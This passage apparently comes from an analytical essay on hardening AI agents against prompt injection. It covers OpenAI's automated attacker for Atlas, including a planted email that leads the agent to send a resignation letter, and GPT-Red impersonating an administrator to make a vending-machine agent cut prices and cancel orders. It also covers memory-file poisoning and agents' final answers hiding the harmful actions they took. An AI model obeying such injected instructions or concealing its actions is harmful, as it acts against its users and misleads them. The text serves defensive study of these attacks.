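Unlike a laboratory test, a live product gives a developer a reason to keep looking for attacks after the model is finished. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published seven months before the company announced GPT-Red, describes how this worked for its browser agent.

OpenAI trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning to hijack the browser agent. Before submitting an attack, the attacker could try it in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise. Outsiders don't see that reasoning, and OpenAI hoped this advantage would let it find weaknesses before they did. The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

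In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, treats it as an order, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

When its automated attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the records of those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. An update from this process had reached all Atlas users by 22 December 2025. OpenAI can also add techniques it sees real attackers using, so the process doesn't depend only on what the automated attacker finds.

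The account shows that OpenAI could find and respond to attacks quickly. It doesn't show how much harder the agent became to attack, because it gives no success rates from before or after the update. KataGo's developers also patched a known weakness, and a variation on the same attack soon beat the patched program. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

### GPT-Red and the vending machine

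OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a working product, an AI agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the system. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders new products. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise in, and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

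GPT-Red achieved all three. It practised in the simulation, then sent the real agent a message with false details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator.

The test shows that an attack developed on a copy can work on the real system, even when the attacker has incomplete information about it. It can't show whether training against GPT-Red makes a system safer, because Vendy was only attacked, not trained that way. Such training might still be useful, because an ordinary customer with enough patience could have tried the same trick.

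### Failures of the model and failures of the system

The vending machine failed because the model accepted a claim about who was speaking and the surrounding software let the model change a price on that basis. Slack records which account sends each message, so a program could have checked the sender against a list of administrators before allowing the change. That check would have worked even if the model had been just as easy to fool.

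Atlas also relies on both the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain important actions, such as sending an email. If that step works, the user can stop an email like the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration even after the model has fallen for the attack. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the demonstration included this step. The December update changed both the model and the safeguards, so even a sharp fall in successful attacks on Atlas couldn't be credited to adversarial training alone.

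Anthropic has published figures for Claude Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that, in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts against the model alone and 2.09 percent with safeguards. The safeguards reduced the success rate by about 70 percent.

An attack's success rate can also miss failures that cause no immediate harm. In *Bad Memory* (2026), researchers planted instructions in the files that agents use to remember things between sessions. One instruction told the agent to install software with a known weakness. GPT-5.2 never installed it, so the attack's success rate was 0 percent. But the model didn't recognise the instruction as malicious, and it moved the text into the most trusted file in the workspace.

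GPT-Red isn't allowed to edit that file, but in this case the agent itself put the attacker's words in it. In a later session, an agent could read them as the user's standing instructions and have no reason to distrust them. If training rewarded a target only for how the current task ends, GPT-5.2's behaviour would count as a success.

### Disclosed flaws and missing incidents

Researchers have repeatedly shown that injections work on products in use. Dziemian and colleagues cite several such demonstrations from 2024 and 2025, including four by the security researcher Rehberger. They don't sort the products by how developers trained the models, so the list can't show whether adversarial training made such flaws rarer.

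Much of the detail about attacks on products known to run adversarially trained models comes from the developers. OpenAI disclosed the resignation attack on Atlas after shipping a fix, and it also reported the weaknesses in dots. These cases show that trained models still fail in products, but they provide little evidence of how often, because developers choose which flaws to describe and usually wait until they have a response.

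A small number of public incidents wouldn't prove that the models are robust either. Suppose a million people use an assistant like Maria's, and each receives 5,000 emails a year. If one email in a million carries an injection, there are 5,000 attacks a year. If 2 percent work, the assistant is hijacked 100 times. Perhaps half of the victims notice, and one in ten of those cases becomes public, which makes five public incidents a year.

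Nobody can infer a model's robustness from the number of incidents without knowing how many attacks took place. If a model became ten times harder to attack while attackers became ten times more active, there would still be five incidents. There could also be none with a vulnerable model, if criminals still found it easier to send people fake invoices.

The contest gives some support to the assumption that many victims notice nothing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took a harmful action, its final answer also passed the tests for hiding that action about 53 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was about 24 percent. Contestants were trying to hide their attacks, as a real thief would. The full record of the agent's actions might reveal what happened, but few people would read it to check a summary of their email.

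Failed attacks also leave few traces. If Maria's assistant ignores the furniture shop's hidden line, she gets her list of meetings and never learns about the attack. OpenAI could publish how many injections its models encountered across its products and how many they followed, but those figures would leave out attacks that neither the model nor the monitoring recognised. In a note on its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same holds for injections.

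Contests on real products could supply some of the missing numbers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated its injection contest several times in 2026 and added a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Bounty organisers can count failed attempts as well as successful ones. But a bounty tests the whole product, including its filters and confirmation steps. To learn what adversarial training contributed, the organisers would also have to switch those protections off and let the same people attack both the model and an earlier one that hadn't had the training.
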